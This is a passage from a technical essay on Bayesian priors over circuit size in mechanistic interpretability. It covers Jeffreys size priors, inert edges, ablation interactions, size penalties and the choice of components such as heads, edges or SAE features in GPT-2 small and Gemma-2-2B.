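Under the Jeffreys size prior, the circuits that include B have a combined probability of 1/12 + 1/4 = 1/3. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives 2/3, which matches the formula with s = 1. The equal prior gives 1/2.

With 200 needed edges, each inert edge has an inclusion probability of 201/202, or 0.995. GPT-2 small would have 32,291 inert edges, and a model drawn from the posterior would include all but about 160 of them on average. The median-probability model, which gave a sensible answer for the obesity data, would contain every edge in the network.

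The formula no longer contains k, the number of candidates, so there is no multiplicity correction. In a regression, the correction arises because useless variables are left out, which lowers the estimate of p. Including an inert edge does no harm, so there is no evidence for leaving it out and it doesn't lower the estimate. Only the needed edges provide information about p, and all of them are included.

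### The small charge that regression makes

The Ockham effect is what stops this from happening in regression. Suppose each inert edge multiplied a circuit's probability by a factor r below 1, as a useless variable does. Given p, each inert edge now contributes 1 − p if it is out and rp if it is in. With m inert edges, the density of p becomes proportional to

p^s × [1 − (1 − r)p]^m

Substituting u = (1 − r)p turns this into a Beta(s+1, m+1) distribution, apart from a negligible cut-off at the top when m is large and r is well below 1. An inert edge's inclusion probability is the average of rp/[1 − (1 − r)p], which works out as

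[r/(1 − r)] × (s+1)/m

In a regression with 100 observations, r is about 1/√100 = 0.1. With s = 200 and m = 32,291, the inclusion probability falls from 0.995 to 0.0007, and the expected number of inert edges from 32,131 to 22.

A much weaker penalty per edge would also put the 200-edge circuit ahead, if it fits perfectly. The full network leads by 1,214 nats, or 0.038 nats for each of its 32,291 inert edges, so any larger penalty is enough. With 100 observations, the Ockham effect penalizes each edge by about 2.3 nats. So the Jeffreys size prior by itself does little to guard against large models. It works in regression because the marginal likelihood has already ruled out most of them.

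### Replacing the prior

The obvious fix is a prior that favours smaller circuits, and the calculation for inert edges extends to other priors. If p has a Beta(1, b) prior, an inert edge's inclusion probability is (s+1)/(s+1+b). Under the Half-p prior, p is at most (k+1)/(2k), so the inclusion probability is the Jeffreys value multiplied by that factor. Under the Poisson prior with mean 1, the number of inert edges included in the circuit also follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, whatever s is.

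The next table applies these results to GPT-2 small with 200 needed edges. The last column gives the log of the ratio of the 200-edge circuit's prior probability to the full network's.

| Prior | Inclusion probability of an inert edge | Expected inert edges | Prior lead of the 200-edge circuit, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys size prior | 0.995 | 32,131 | −1,214 |
| Beta(1,2) | 0.990 | 31,973 | −1,204 |
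| Equal | 0.5 | 16,146 | 0 |
| Half-p | 0.4975 | 16,066 | 21,307 |
| Jeffreys, capped at 1,000 edges | 0.025 | 796 | No limit |
| Beta(1, k) | 0.006 | 199 | 43,683 |
| Poisson, mean 1 | 0.00003 | 1 | 302,978 |

Beta(1,2), one of the priors that Berger and colleagues recommend for regression, hardly helps. Half-p does select the right circuit in this idealized case, because it satisfies strong parsimony and so never favours a circuit over a smaller one inside it. But it gives an inert edge an inclusion probability of 0.4975, just below the median-probability model's threshold of 0.5, and a reader can learn nothing about the edge from that value. An improvement of 0.01 nats would be enough to include the edge, and with 100 prompts that is a change in average KL divergence of only 0.0001.

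Beta(1, k) handles inert edges well, but its posterior still includes, on average, about as many inert edges as needed ones, which would suggest that the behaviour uses 400 edges. The Poisson prior does best because it makes large circuits almost impossible from the outset, which is also why it was hard to defend as a description of belief.

Estimating p from the outputs would be worse than any of these. The full network always fits best, so the empirical-Bayes estimate would always be 1.

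A cap on size excludes the full network by assumption. Hahn and Carvalho mention such a cap for regression as a way to save computation, and suggest letting it grow with the square root or the logarithm of the number of variables. For GPT-2 small, these caps would be about 180 and 10 edges. Hahn and Carvalho warn that little can be said about the result if the cap is too small.

A cap that is too large causes a less visible problem. Suppose sizes from 0 to 1,000 are equally probable and larger ones impossible. Among circuits that contain the 200 needed edges, the total probability of size d + 1 is (d+1)/(d − 199) times that of size d. This ratio is always above 1, so the posterior concentrates near the cap, and the expected size is 996. With a cap of 5,000, it would be 4,976. The most probable circuit is still the right one, but anyone who estimated the mechanism's size from the posterior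 would get a number close to the cap they had chosen.

### The number of prompts is the analyst's choice

In practice, few edges are exactly inert. Most change the output by some minute amount, so every circuit short of the full network has a KL divergence slightly above zero. The full network then overtakes a circuit C as soon as

n > log [P(C) / P(full)] / KL(C)

The right-hand side is finite for every prior that gives the full network any probability, and the researcher can raise n at will. If the 200-edge circuit has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, the full network overtakes it at about 42,600 prompts under Half-p, 87,400 under Beta(1, k) and 606,000 under the Poisson prior. Circuits of intermediate size would overtake it sooner. These numbers are plausible, given that Wang and colleagues used 100,000 prompts.

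As a regression analyst collects more data, the inference converges on the true subset of variables, provided the useless variables have coefficients of exactly zero. For a circuit researcher, it converges on the full network, which is in a sense the right answer because the full network produced the outputs. If circuit size is capped, it converges on the best-fitting circuit that the cap allows.

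Statisticians have met this problem before, in a different form. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, consider models that are useful approximations but not exactly true. As the sample grows, an ordinary posterior favours more and more complex models, even when a simple one describes the data well enough for every practical purpose. Their remedy is to condition on the observed data lying close to what the model would produce, instead of matching it exactly. If closeness means a KL divergence below an unknown tolerance with mean 1/α, the resulting "coarsened" posterior is approximately the ordinary one with the likelihood raised to the power 1/(1 + n/α). The effective sample size becomes

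1 / (1/n + 1/α)

which never exceeds α. In one of Miller and Dunson's simulations, the outcome depends on one variable through a slightly curved line, and four useless variables are correlated with it. Between 100 and 50,000 observations, the ordinary posterior moves towards models with extra coefficients, which compensate for the missing curve. The coarsened posterior with α = 50 stays with the correct two, a constant and a slope. They chose that α using their knowledge of the true curve, which they call cheating.

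For circuits, coarsening keeps the number of prompts, n, from overwhelming a prior that favours small circuits. It does not fix the Jeffreys size prior, which favours the full network even with no prompts. It also leaves the inclusion probabilities of inert edges unchanged, because their likelihood ratio is 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1.

The value of α also determines the circuit's size. Suppose ablating every edge gives a KL divergence of 5 nats, and the researcher would tolerate 0.05, so that α = 20. Even a perfect circuit can then gain at most 100 nats over the empty one. Under Half-p, a circuit of d edges must gain the log of the number of circuits of that size to beat the empty circuit, so 100 nats is enough for 11 edges. For a 200-edge circuit with a KL divergence of 0.5 to beat the empty circuit, α must be at least 270. A researcher who tried several values of α until the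 circuit looked reasonable would be choosing its size by hand.

### Scoring against the right answers

A smaller circuit can score better than the full network if both are judged against the correct answers, but not if they are judged against the full network's own outputs. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) give an example from a graph neural network, which passes messages between the nodes of a graph. They trained it to find shortest-path distances, with a penalty that pushed most weights towards zero. They then extracted a circuit of 10 parameters from the 18,240 edges in its computation graph. Earlier theory had predicted this number for the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a classic method for finding shortest paths.

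On hundreds of random graphs much larger than those used in training, the circuit's error against the true distances was 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit raised the error to about 21,870. The other 18,230 edges apparently made the network slightly less accurate, so the circuit could win a fair comparison on fit alone.

This advantage does not hold on every task. A second network learned shortest paths together with a simpler task, deciding which nodes are reachable from a starting point. Its 11-edge circuit was again slightly better than the full network on distances (0.0499 against 0.0519), but it got 98.3% of the reachability answers right, while the full network got them all right.

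Even the first circuit would have difficulty overcoming the Jeffreys size prior, which favours the full network over any one 10-edge circuit by 83 nats. The error measure is not a log probability, so it does not convert directly to nats. If the difference of 0.0033 were in nats per graph, the circuit would need about 25,000 test graphs to offset the prior. Scoring against correct answers also does not help exclude inert edges. These edges affect neither the correct answers nor the network's outputs, so their inclusion probability is still (s+1)/(s+2).

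Changing the standard also changes the question, because the circuit that best performs a task need not be the part that produces the network's behaviour, including its mistakes. The two may be nearly the same in a network trained to run a known algorithm, but they can differ greatly in a language model, as DiscoGP's circuit for IOI showed.

### Size as a cost

All these repairs try to make a probability do a job that it is badly suited to. The researcher doesn't believe that the other 32,291 edges are absent. They want a shorter account, and are willing to give up some accuracy to get it. In regression, Hahn and Carvalho handle that preference by selecting variables after the inference. The inference gives a best set of predictions, which usually involves all the variables, and the analyst then looks for the sparse set of coefficients γ that minimizes

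λ × (number of variables in γ) + average squared gap between γ's predictions and the best ones

Here λ is the penalty for each variable included, and it does not change the inclusion probabilities. In practice they plot the loss in predictive accuracy against the number of variables and suggest reporting the smallest model whose accuracy is not clearly worse than that of the full posterior.

On US crime data with 47 observations and 15 candidate variables, the highest-probability model was the full one. The median-probability model had 11 variables under equal priors, four of them with inclusion probabilities of only 0.51 or 0.52, and seven variables under a prior that averages over p. The paper's own procedure chose the same seven variables under all three priors tested. Those seven explained 82.6% of the variation in the sample, compared with 85.4% for the 11.

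The second step of this procedure resembles a circuit search more closely than Bayesian variable selection does. It starts from a full predictor that the analyst already has, and asks how much of it can go. For a circuit, the full network is that predictor, and the natural loss is

Loss(C) = KL(C) + λd

This has the same form as a pruning threshold or a penalty on open gates, so researchers who use those methods are already doing something close to it. The difference is that λ is now interpreted as the faithfulness, in nats per prompt, that the researcher would give up to remove one edge from the explanation. It implies nothing about how many edges take part, and no hidden prior shifts when n changes. More prompts only improve the estimate of KL(C).

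A penalty of λ nats per edge removes both of the earlier problems. An inert edge adds to the penalty without lowering the KL divergence, so any positive λ excludes it. The full network still has the lowest KL divergence, but it beats a 200-edge circuit with a KL divergence of 0.5 only if λ is below 0.5/32,291, or about 0.000015 nats per edge. Hardly anyone who wants a readable explanation would set λ that low.

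The data don't determine λ, which is a weakness. Two researchers with different patience will report different circuits, and neither will be wrong. That still seems preferable to a prior that looks objective but has the same choice hidden in n, α or a cap.

### The best case for keeping a prior

Hahn and Carvalho accept that when the goal is to isolate the important variables, as in a controlled experiment, the analyst needs a prior that gives some probability to an effect of exactly zero. A circuit researcher can be in that position too, because it can be uncertain which edges matter. The network is fixed, but the prompts are a sample, and an edge that seems to matter on 100 sentences may not matter on the next 100. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use bootstrapping, which means recomputing the attribution scores on resampled sets of prompts, to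 find edges whose scores are consistent.

A Bayesian version would treat the measured effects as the data. For each edge, the researcher records how much ablating it changes the output on each of n prompts. The average effect over all possible prompts, which is unknown and could be zero, acts as a regression coefficient, and the variation between prompts acts as noise. Averaging over the possible sizes of the effect restores the Ockham effect, which is a factor of roughly 1/√n for an edge with no average effect. Inert edges now count as failures and lower p, so the Jeffreys size prior can correct for the number of edges tested, as it does with genes. The full network no longer wins automatically, because the model no longer compares circuits by how well they copy the outputs.

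*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a broader argument for this kind of treatment. It treats an explanation as a simplified model inferred from a finite number of observations of a network, and argues that researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, which explanations they allow and how they measure error. The title refers to a study in which an analysis of brain scans, not corrected for multiple comparisons, found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. A prior that corrects for multiplicity is a reasonable defence against that kind of error.

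The case for such a prior is good, but only as a way to help decide which edges have a detectable average effect. The prior can't determine how many of those edges an explanation should list, and with enough prompts nearly every edge will have a detectable effect. The researcher would have to choose a minimum effect size, which is again a decision about what is worth reporting. The approach also requires that each edge's effect not depend on what else has been ablated.

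### Why effects don't add up

Edges often lack such an effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the damage from ablating a set of components is the sum of the individual damages plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group in the set. A faithfulness score is measured by ablating everything outside the circuit, so it includes all the interactions among the omitted components.

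Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, work out the simplest case, two edges that enter the same component. If ablating them changes the component's input by small amounts a and b, the interaction is approximately

aᵀ Q b

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the task score with respect to that input. If the rest of the network responded in a straight line, Q would be zero and the effects would add. Real networks bend, and the joint effect can be larger or smaller than the sum, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) also notes.

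These terms can be large in IOI. Three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the right name's logit advantage by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Ablating all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects would predict. The paper also proves that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to a useless component in every single-component measurement on the intact network. The formula (s+1)/(s+2) relies on a sharp division of edges into needed and inert, which fails here because a backup becomes needed only when the name movers are removed.

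Interactions can also make a larger ablation less harmful than a smaller one. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit did. With those 26 gone, some of the remaining heads must have been shifting the output towards the wrong name. A rule with a fixed penalty per component still gives every circuit a score, but nobody can find the best circuit by evaluating the components separately.

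Many circuit-finding methods are tested on small transformers that researchers compile from known programs. These benchmarks may hide the problem, because Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction between a component and the paths around it in 99 of 129 such programs.

The choice of ablation matters for the same reason, since it sets the conditions in which the remaining components work. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads on IOI in two ways, by corrupting one head in a clean run and by restoring one head in a corrupted run. The rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompt merely swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when it used unrelated names. An improvement of 5 nats from adding an edge is therefore an improvement under one ablation, and may be 2 nats or nothing under another. (The full network is the exception. Nothing in it is ablated,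 so its KL divergence is zero under every method, and the first derivation holds regardless.)

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the effect on circuits of equal size, where any prior that depends only on size cancels out. They swapped some edges of published circuits for others, used the KL divergence to choose the better circuit in each pair, and then checked which one agreed more often with the full network's answers on new prompts. On the task of completing a span of years, the chosen circuit agreed less often than the other in 4.4% of pairs when the ablation used values from other prompts, and in 53.4% when it used zeros. In those zero-ablation mistakes, it agreed 25.5 percentage points less often on average.

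Part of that gap comes from the design, because the check on new prompts used values from other prompts, as that method does, and so favoured it. But even with the same kind of ablation in both steps, the KL divergence misranked 13% to 24% of pairs of circuits from four standard discovery methods, and no prior on size could have corrected those choices.

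## Deciding what counts as one component

A prior on size gives all subsets of the same size the same probability, so it needs a fixed list of interchangeable candidates. A geneticist can take that list from a catalogue of known genes, but a circuit researcher has to draw one up and can divide the same computation into heads, edges, neurons or features. With features, the length of the list also depends on the chosen dictionary size.

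Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits in Gemma-2-2B at several levels of detail. The model has 234 heads and MLPs in total, and its MLPs contain 239,616 neurons. Public sparse autoencoders, one for each of its 26 layers, have 425,984 features in total, and a wider set has 1,703,936. Li and Subramani scored each feature with EAP-IG, which gives zero to any feature with the same value on the normal and corrupted prompts, so only about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example had a nonzero score.

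Any of these numbers could serve as k. The table shows the penalties each would imply under the Jeffreys size prior. The last column is for a circuit that already has 226 components, the average number of features in Li and Subramani's circuits at their main setting.

| Candidates | k | Penalty for the first, nats | Penalty for one more after 226, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 234 | 5.5 | – |
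| Features scored on one example, lowest | 10,700 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| Features scored on one example, highest | 31,100 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 12.4 | – |
| All features | 425,984 | 13.0 | 7.5 |
| All features, wider dictionary | 1,703,936 | 14.3 | 8.9 |

Counting all 425,984 features instead of 10,700 adds about 3.7 nats to the penalty for each feature, or more than 800 nats for a circuit of 226 features.

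For multiplicity correction, k should count the candidates that could have entered the circuit by mistake. A feature with the same value on the original and corrupted prompts could not have entered, just as a constant variable cannot enter a regression, so the smaller counts, which leave such features out, are easier to defend. But these counts vary between examples and with the corrupted prompt, because changing more words changes more features. They are therefore a poor basis for a belief about how many features the network uses, which should not depend on the researcher's choice of corrupted prompt.

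There may also be no single subset to find. On the IOI task, Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that appeared in at least half of the per-example circuits, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Ablating the top-scoring tenth of features for each example instead lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A prior over subsets assumes that one subset does the task on every prompt, but no subset of these candidate features seems to do so.

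### Duplicates and split features

A larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. It can also contain near-duplicate features. Both change the prior even though the network stays the same.

Suppose the list contains two features, A and B, and a new dictionary replaces B with three copies, any one of which can do what B did. The next table, calculated from the formulas for the two priors, groups the circuits by what they can do.

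| The circuit contains | Jeffreys, one B | Jeffreys, three copies | Equal, one B | Equal, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/3 | 4/20 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| A only | 1/6 | 1/20 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| B only | 1/6 | 6/20 | 1/4 | 7/16 |
| A and B | 1/3 | 9/20 | 1/4 | 7/16 |

When B is a single component, "A only" and "B only" are equally probable. If B is replaced by three copies, and "B only" means any explanation that includes at least one copy of B but not A, then "B only" is six times as probable as "A only" under the Jeffreys size prior and seven times as probable under the equal prior. With ten copies, it is 55 times as probable under the Jeffreys size prior and 1,023 times as probable under the equal prior.

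Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, studied this problem in regression. Under a common prior for the coefficients, the marginal likelihood is the same however many copies a model includes, so the data don't offset the extra prior probability. By their formula, with 100 observations and equal priors, four copies of a useless variable give a posterior probability of at least 60% that at least one belongs in the model, whatever the data show. Under the Jeffreys size prior, that minimum is below 3% if five of 100 other candidates are in the model. Barbieri and colleagues find that Jeffreys-type priors handle redundancy much better, though copies still raise the odds that at least one belongs roughly in proportion to their number.

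Duplicates can also hide a component that matters. Suppose again that five of 100 other candidates are in and the rest are out, and that we know from the data that at least one of three copies is needed. Under the Jeffreys size prior, each copy has an inclusion probability of about 0.36, so the median-probability model leaves out all three. Barbieri and colleagues point out that the relevant quantity for prediction is the joint probability that at least one copy belongs.

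Splitting instead lowers the circuit's prior probability when the circuit needs all the pieces. If B1, B2 and B3 each handle a different context and the behaviour involves all three, a circuit that needed one feature now needs three. In the example above, its prior probability under the Jeffreys size prior falls from 1/6 to 1/20. Researchers seldom know in advance whether the pieces are substitutes or are all needed.

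Li and Subramani's results suggest that splitting does not always break up circuits. They compared the two dictionary widths on three tasks, measuring how much of each example's circuit belonged to the circuit shared across examples. With four times as many features, this share stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on the third. The larger dictionary would still raise the penalty for the first feature by 1.4 nats.

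### Diluting the prior among similar candidates

George's *Dilution Priors* (2010) handles redundant candidates by spreading probability evenly over neighbourhoods of similar models, then dividing each neighbourhood's share among its members. In the example with A and B, the probability that a circuit contains B in some form would stay at one half, however many copies of B the dictionary held. George notes that averaging over unknown inclusion probabilities does not achieve this. Under the Jeffreys size prior, which is such an average, the probability of "A only" falls from 1/6 to 1/20 as copies of B are added.

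George sketches several ways to build a dilution prior for regression. One is to replace the outcome with random noise, find the subset of a given size that best fits the noise, and repeat this many times. A subset's prior is the fraction of trials in which it fits best, so near-identical subsets split the probability between them. This takes a lot of computation, because every trial must search all the subsets.

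A version that takes less computation multiplies each subset's prior by the determinant of the correlation matrix of its variables. This determinant is 1 if the variables are uncorrelated and approaches 0 as they become redundant. For two variables with a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.19. But the determinant is always 1 for a subset with one variable, so {B1}, {B2} and {B3} would each keep their full weight, and B would still count three times.

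George's most general construction weights each model by the sum of its distances from all the others. Three equally distant models each get one third of the prior probability. If two of them become identical, they get a quarter each and the third gets a half. This works for any models whose predictions a researcher can compare, including circuits. But comparing circuits by their outputs would be a mistake, because all faithful circuits have nearly the same output, even those that share few edges. They would count as near-duplicates and could lose prior probability just for being faithful.

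For circuits, it makes more sense to compare the features themselves, for example by the angle between their directions or how often they are active together. A researcher could group similar features and count each group as one candidate. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) similarly uses clusters of correlated predictors to set prior selection probabilities in regression, though only as an illustration.

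For exact copies, Barbieri and colleagues give a simple formula. If an ordinary variable has inclusion probability p, each of m copies gets

1 − (1 − p)^(1/m)

If p = 0.5 and there are three copies, each copy gets a probability of 0.21, and the chance that at least one is included stays at 0.5. The low individual probabilities make the median-probability model even more likely to leave out the whole group, so the researcher has to report a probability for the group. Barbieri and colleagues find it much less clear what to recommend for other patterns of correlation.

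Dilution also has a drawback when someone wants to compare two particular models. George argues that how the two compare should not depend on whether a third is considered, and prefers equal priors for that purpose. In economics, the choice between dilution and uniform priors seems to affect explanations more than predictions. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes a comparison in which the two priors predicted about equally well but gave very different inclusion probabilities, which usually interest a circuit researcher more than the predictions do.

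Another option is stacking, which avoids priors over models altogether. It weights models according to how well their combined predictions do on held-out data. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) notes that duplicate models do not affect it. But stacking produces a blend of predictions, which does not identify the components that matter.

### Why heads, edges and features cannot share one ranking

Circuits measured in different units cannot be ranked by size. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit has 26 heads, and Conmy and colleagues' edge-level version of it has 1,041 edges. The edge-level version describes much the same mechanism but also specifies which connections matter, so it is not 40 times as complicated.

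Ablating a head has the same effect as ablating all the edges that leave it, so a set of heads can be translated into a set of edges, though not generally the reverse. No such translation exists for features, because the features Li and Subramani used describe the residual stream after each layer, which adds up the outputs of many heads and MLPs. One head can contribute to many features, each of which can draw on many heads. A set of heads is therefore never a subset of a set of features, so the posterior-odds formula, which compares a circuit with the same circuit plus one component, cannot compare a circuit of heads with a circuit of features.

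Ranking by d would also favor units that leave part of the computation uncounted. At Li and Subramani's main setting, the average feature circuit had 226 features and the average neuron circuit had 2,242 neurons, and the two kinds were about equally necessary for the tasks. But each autoencoder leaves between 6% and 53% of the variance at its layer unexplained. Li and Subramani add this remainder back into the network and leave it in place when they ablate features, so it can contribute to the output without adding to d.

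The choice of unit changes the conclusions too. On Gemma-2-2B, ablating a task's own heads and MLPs did no more damage to that task than ablating another task's. With features or neurons, ablating a task's own circuit removed nearly 30 percentage points more of the task's baseline accuracy, on average, than ablating another task's. A paper that reports that two tasks share a mechanism should therefore specify the unit.

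### Lists that mix several kinds of candidate

Some explanations combine different kinds of units, such as a few heads and the features they act on. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so if they were put in one list with all 425,984 features, a random subset of ten would contain 0.005 heads on average. Under the Jeffreys size prior, the penalty for the first component would be 13 nats, whether it was a head or a feature.

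*Bayesian variable and hazard structure selection in the General Hazard model* deals with a similar imbalance in survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as death. A variable can change the risk at each moment, stretch or compress the time scale, or do both. This gives four types of model, the most general of which lets different variables act in different ways. With ten variables, 99.7% of the 1,049,599 possible models are of the general type, so a uniform prior over models puts almost all its probability on that type.

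*Bayesian variable and hazard structure selection in the General Hazard model* therefore puts the Jeffreys size prior on the number of variables, then gives each of the four types a probability of one quarter. In the general type, a variable can have one or two effects, so the prior also makes every possible total number of effects equally probable and divides each total's probability equally among the models with that total. In simulations where the analyst assumed the correct basic shape for the risk over time, the method selected the true type at least 89% of the time. With the wrong shape and half of the event times unobserved, it selected the true type only 36% to 55% of the time in one scenario.

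A network version could use one size prior for the number of heads and another for the number of features. The penalty would then be 5.3 nats for the first head and still 13 nats for the first feature. This seems fairer to the heads, but a researcher could equally well start with the number of layers involved or the total number of components. The survival paper acknowledges that its own order of layers is only one of several possibilities, each of which defines "no preference" differently.

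### Priors over graphs

Each edge also leads into a particular component, which a flat list ignores. Researchers who infer Bayesian networks, which are graphs of the direct influences among variables, face a similar problem. *Beyond Uniform Priors in Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2017) explains that a uniform prior over graphs links each pair of variables with a probability of about one half, much as the equal prior gives each edge an even chance of being included. Many researchers therefore cap a node's number of parents, the variables with arrows into it. This hurts accuracy if the cap is too low.

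An alternative is to make every number of parents equally probable. With n variables, a node with j parents has (n − 1)! / (j! (n − 1 − j)!) possible parent sets, as *Being Bayesian about Network Structure* (2013) notes, so one can divide the probability of each j equally among those sets. This applies the Jeffreys size prior to each node separately. *Bayesian structure learning using dynamic programming and MCMC* (2012) warns that the resulting prior over whole graphs is even further from uniform than the alternative it considers, partly because the order of the variables is unknown and some graphs fit many more orders than others. A transformer's layers have a fixed order, so this complication doesn't arise there.

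Independent uniform priors on the number of edges arriving at each place in a network concentrate the total number of edges in a narrow range. GPT-2 small has 445 such places: three inputs for each of 144 heads, one for each of 12 MLPs, and the final output. If a place has m possible incoming edges and every number from 0 to m is equally probable, the mean is m/2 and the variance is m(m + 2)/12. Summing the means and variances over all 445 places gives an expected total of about 16,245 edges, with a standard deviation of 528.

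A prior that is even-handed about each component therefore puts almost all its probability on circuits that contain about half the graph, as the equal prior does. A circuit of 1,041 edges is 29 standard deviations below the mean. The Jeffreys size prior avoids this by using one unknown inclusion probability for all edges, so finding few edges in one place lowers the expected number elsewhere. A parent-based prior for circuits would need a similar link between components, or a strong preference for few parents.

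### The prior as a code

One way to compare different lists of components is by the number of bits needed to name a circuit using each list. Any prior defines a code in which a subset S with probability P(S) gets a codeword of about −log₂ P(S) bits, so more probable subsets get shorter codewords. *Learning Bayesian Networks with Local Structure* (2013) uses the same relation in reverse, setting the log prior of a network's structure to minus its description length.

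The Jeffreys size prior corresponds to a two-part code that gives a subset's size, then identifies the subset among those of that size. With k components, the size takes log₂(k + 1) bits, which is 15 bits in GPT-2 small. Identifying a 200-edge circuit takes another 1,751 bits, for a total of 1,766. The full network takes only the first 15 bits because it is the only subset of its size, so this prior makes it about 2^1,751 times as probable as the 200-edge circuit. Under the equal prior, every circuit takes 32,491 bits, one for each edge in the network.

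These lengths measure how much information it takes to specify a subset, not how hard the subset is to understand. "All the edges" is a short message, but nobody can follow how 32,491 edges interact. The code also gives the same length to a 200-edge circuit and to the network without those 200 edges, because specifying either one identifies the other.

Counting bits allows a limited comparison between different units. Naming Wang and colleagues' 26 heads out of 144 takes about 102 bits, and naming Conmy and colleagues' 1,041 edges takes about 6,650. But the shorter message leaves out how the heads connect, so a fair comparison also has to consider what a reader can reconstruct from each description.

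### Description length for features

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed a comparison of this kind for sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the active features and their strengths, along with a decoder that turns them back into activations. Among autoencoders that reconstruct the activations within a chosen tolerance, the best is the one with the shortest total message. If d features out of k are active and each strength takes B bits, the message for one token is at most about

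d × (B + log₂ k) bits

Identifying each feature takes log₂ k bits, which is the penalty under a complexity prior with κ = 1. The message gets longer with both the number of features per token and the size of the dictionary, so the formula discourages the extreme sparsity that counting only features per token would favor.

For an autoencoder on GPT-2 small with 65 of 25,000 features active and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have a separate entry for every possible 128-token text, so that only one feature is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the autoencoder needs, but by a much smaller margin.

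They also trained autoencoders on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared those with equal reconstruction error. Features that looked like pen strokes gave the shortest description. Wider, sparser autoencoders learned something close to whole digits, and narrower, denser ones learned small fragments. This early result was encouraging, but MNIST images are far simpler than a language model's activations.

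The proposal also gives a rule for when to split features. Suppose A and B are each present 10% of the time. An autoencoder can represent them with two features, or with three: "A alone", "B alone" and "both". Using three always gives fewer active features on average. But if A and B are independent, three features take 0.95 bits per token and two take 0.94, so the rule favors two. If A and B occur together 9% of the time, three features take 0.60 bits and two still take 0.94, so the rule favors three.

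Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that their comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder loses some information (it explains 93% of the variance) and the alternatives lose none. They also leave out the bits needed to describe the decoder, because that number is fixed while the number of tokens can grow. That is reasonable for a large body of text but not for a single behaviour. A decoder with 25,000 × 768 entries takes 134 million bits at 7 bits each. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token, so it needs about 34,000 tokens to offset the decoder, and a hundred IOI sentences contain only a couple of thousand.

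A more basic difficulty is that the method assumes independent additivity, meaning that a reader can understand each feature separately and add up the explanations. Ayonrinde and colleagues defend this as a requirement for interpretability, since nobody can keep track of every possible combination of features. But the backup heads in IOI show that the parts of a network can depend heavily on one another, which explaining each part separately would miss.

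Ayonrinde and colleagues suggested that arranging features in trees would shorten descriptions, because a child feature needs no bits when its parent is inactive. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) built an autoencoder with this structure in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Each general feature has its own small dictionary of more specific features, at most one of which can be active at a time. For example, one general feature for marriage has sub-features for divorce and engagement. With 16 or 64 sub-features per parent, the design reconstructed activations from Gemma-2-2B better than a standard autoencoder did.

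Such a hierarchy could help with choosing k. A researcher could apply a size prior to the general features first, then use at most 6 bits to choose among 64 sub-features. Splitting a feature within its family would no longer add candidates to the main list. However, the researcher still decides how many parents and children to train, and two levels may not match the structure of the network's concepts.

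### Counting entities or measuring information

In their framework of explanatory virtues, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish parsimony, the number of entities an explanation mentions, from conciseness, the number of bits needed to state it, and from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. The size priors discussed here are all based on parsimony. Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that it is often unclear what counts as an entity, and that a simple count treats a very complicated object and a very simple one as equal. Both problems arise in Gemma-2-2B, where one MLP counts as a single component in one list and as 9,216 neurons in another.

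They also call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit improves the log probability it gives the data minus its complexity. When complexity is a code length in nats, this quantity is the log prior plus the log likelihood, so a hard-to-vary explanation is a local peak in the posterior. The Jeffreys code would again make the full network the highest peak, so which explanation comes out best depends on the complexity measure the researcher uses.

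The other two measures also have problems. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and its value depends on the programming language used. Conciseness depends on what the reader already knows, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi include in their definition as a background theory. Someone who has read Wang and colleagues can identify 11 heads from the phrase "the name movers and their backups", while anyone else needs the full list and an explanation of what each head does.

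## Rival circuits that fit equally well

If two circuits of the same size fit equally well, they have the same posterior probability under every size prior.

A size prior can favour a slightly smaller circuit far too strongly. The Jeffreys size prior makes a 180-edge circuit in GPT-2 small about 103 nats more probable than a 200-edge circuit that fits equally well. A thousand such 200-edge circuits together would still be 96 nats less probable than the smaller one. This preference is too strong because a difference of 20 edges can easily come from where an optimiser happened to stop.

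### Two circuits for the same task

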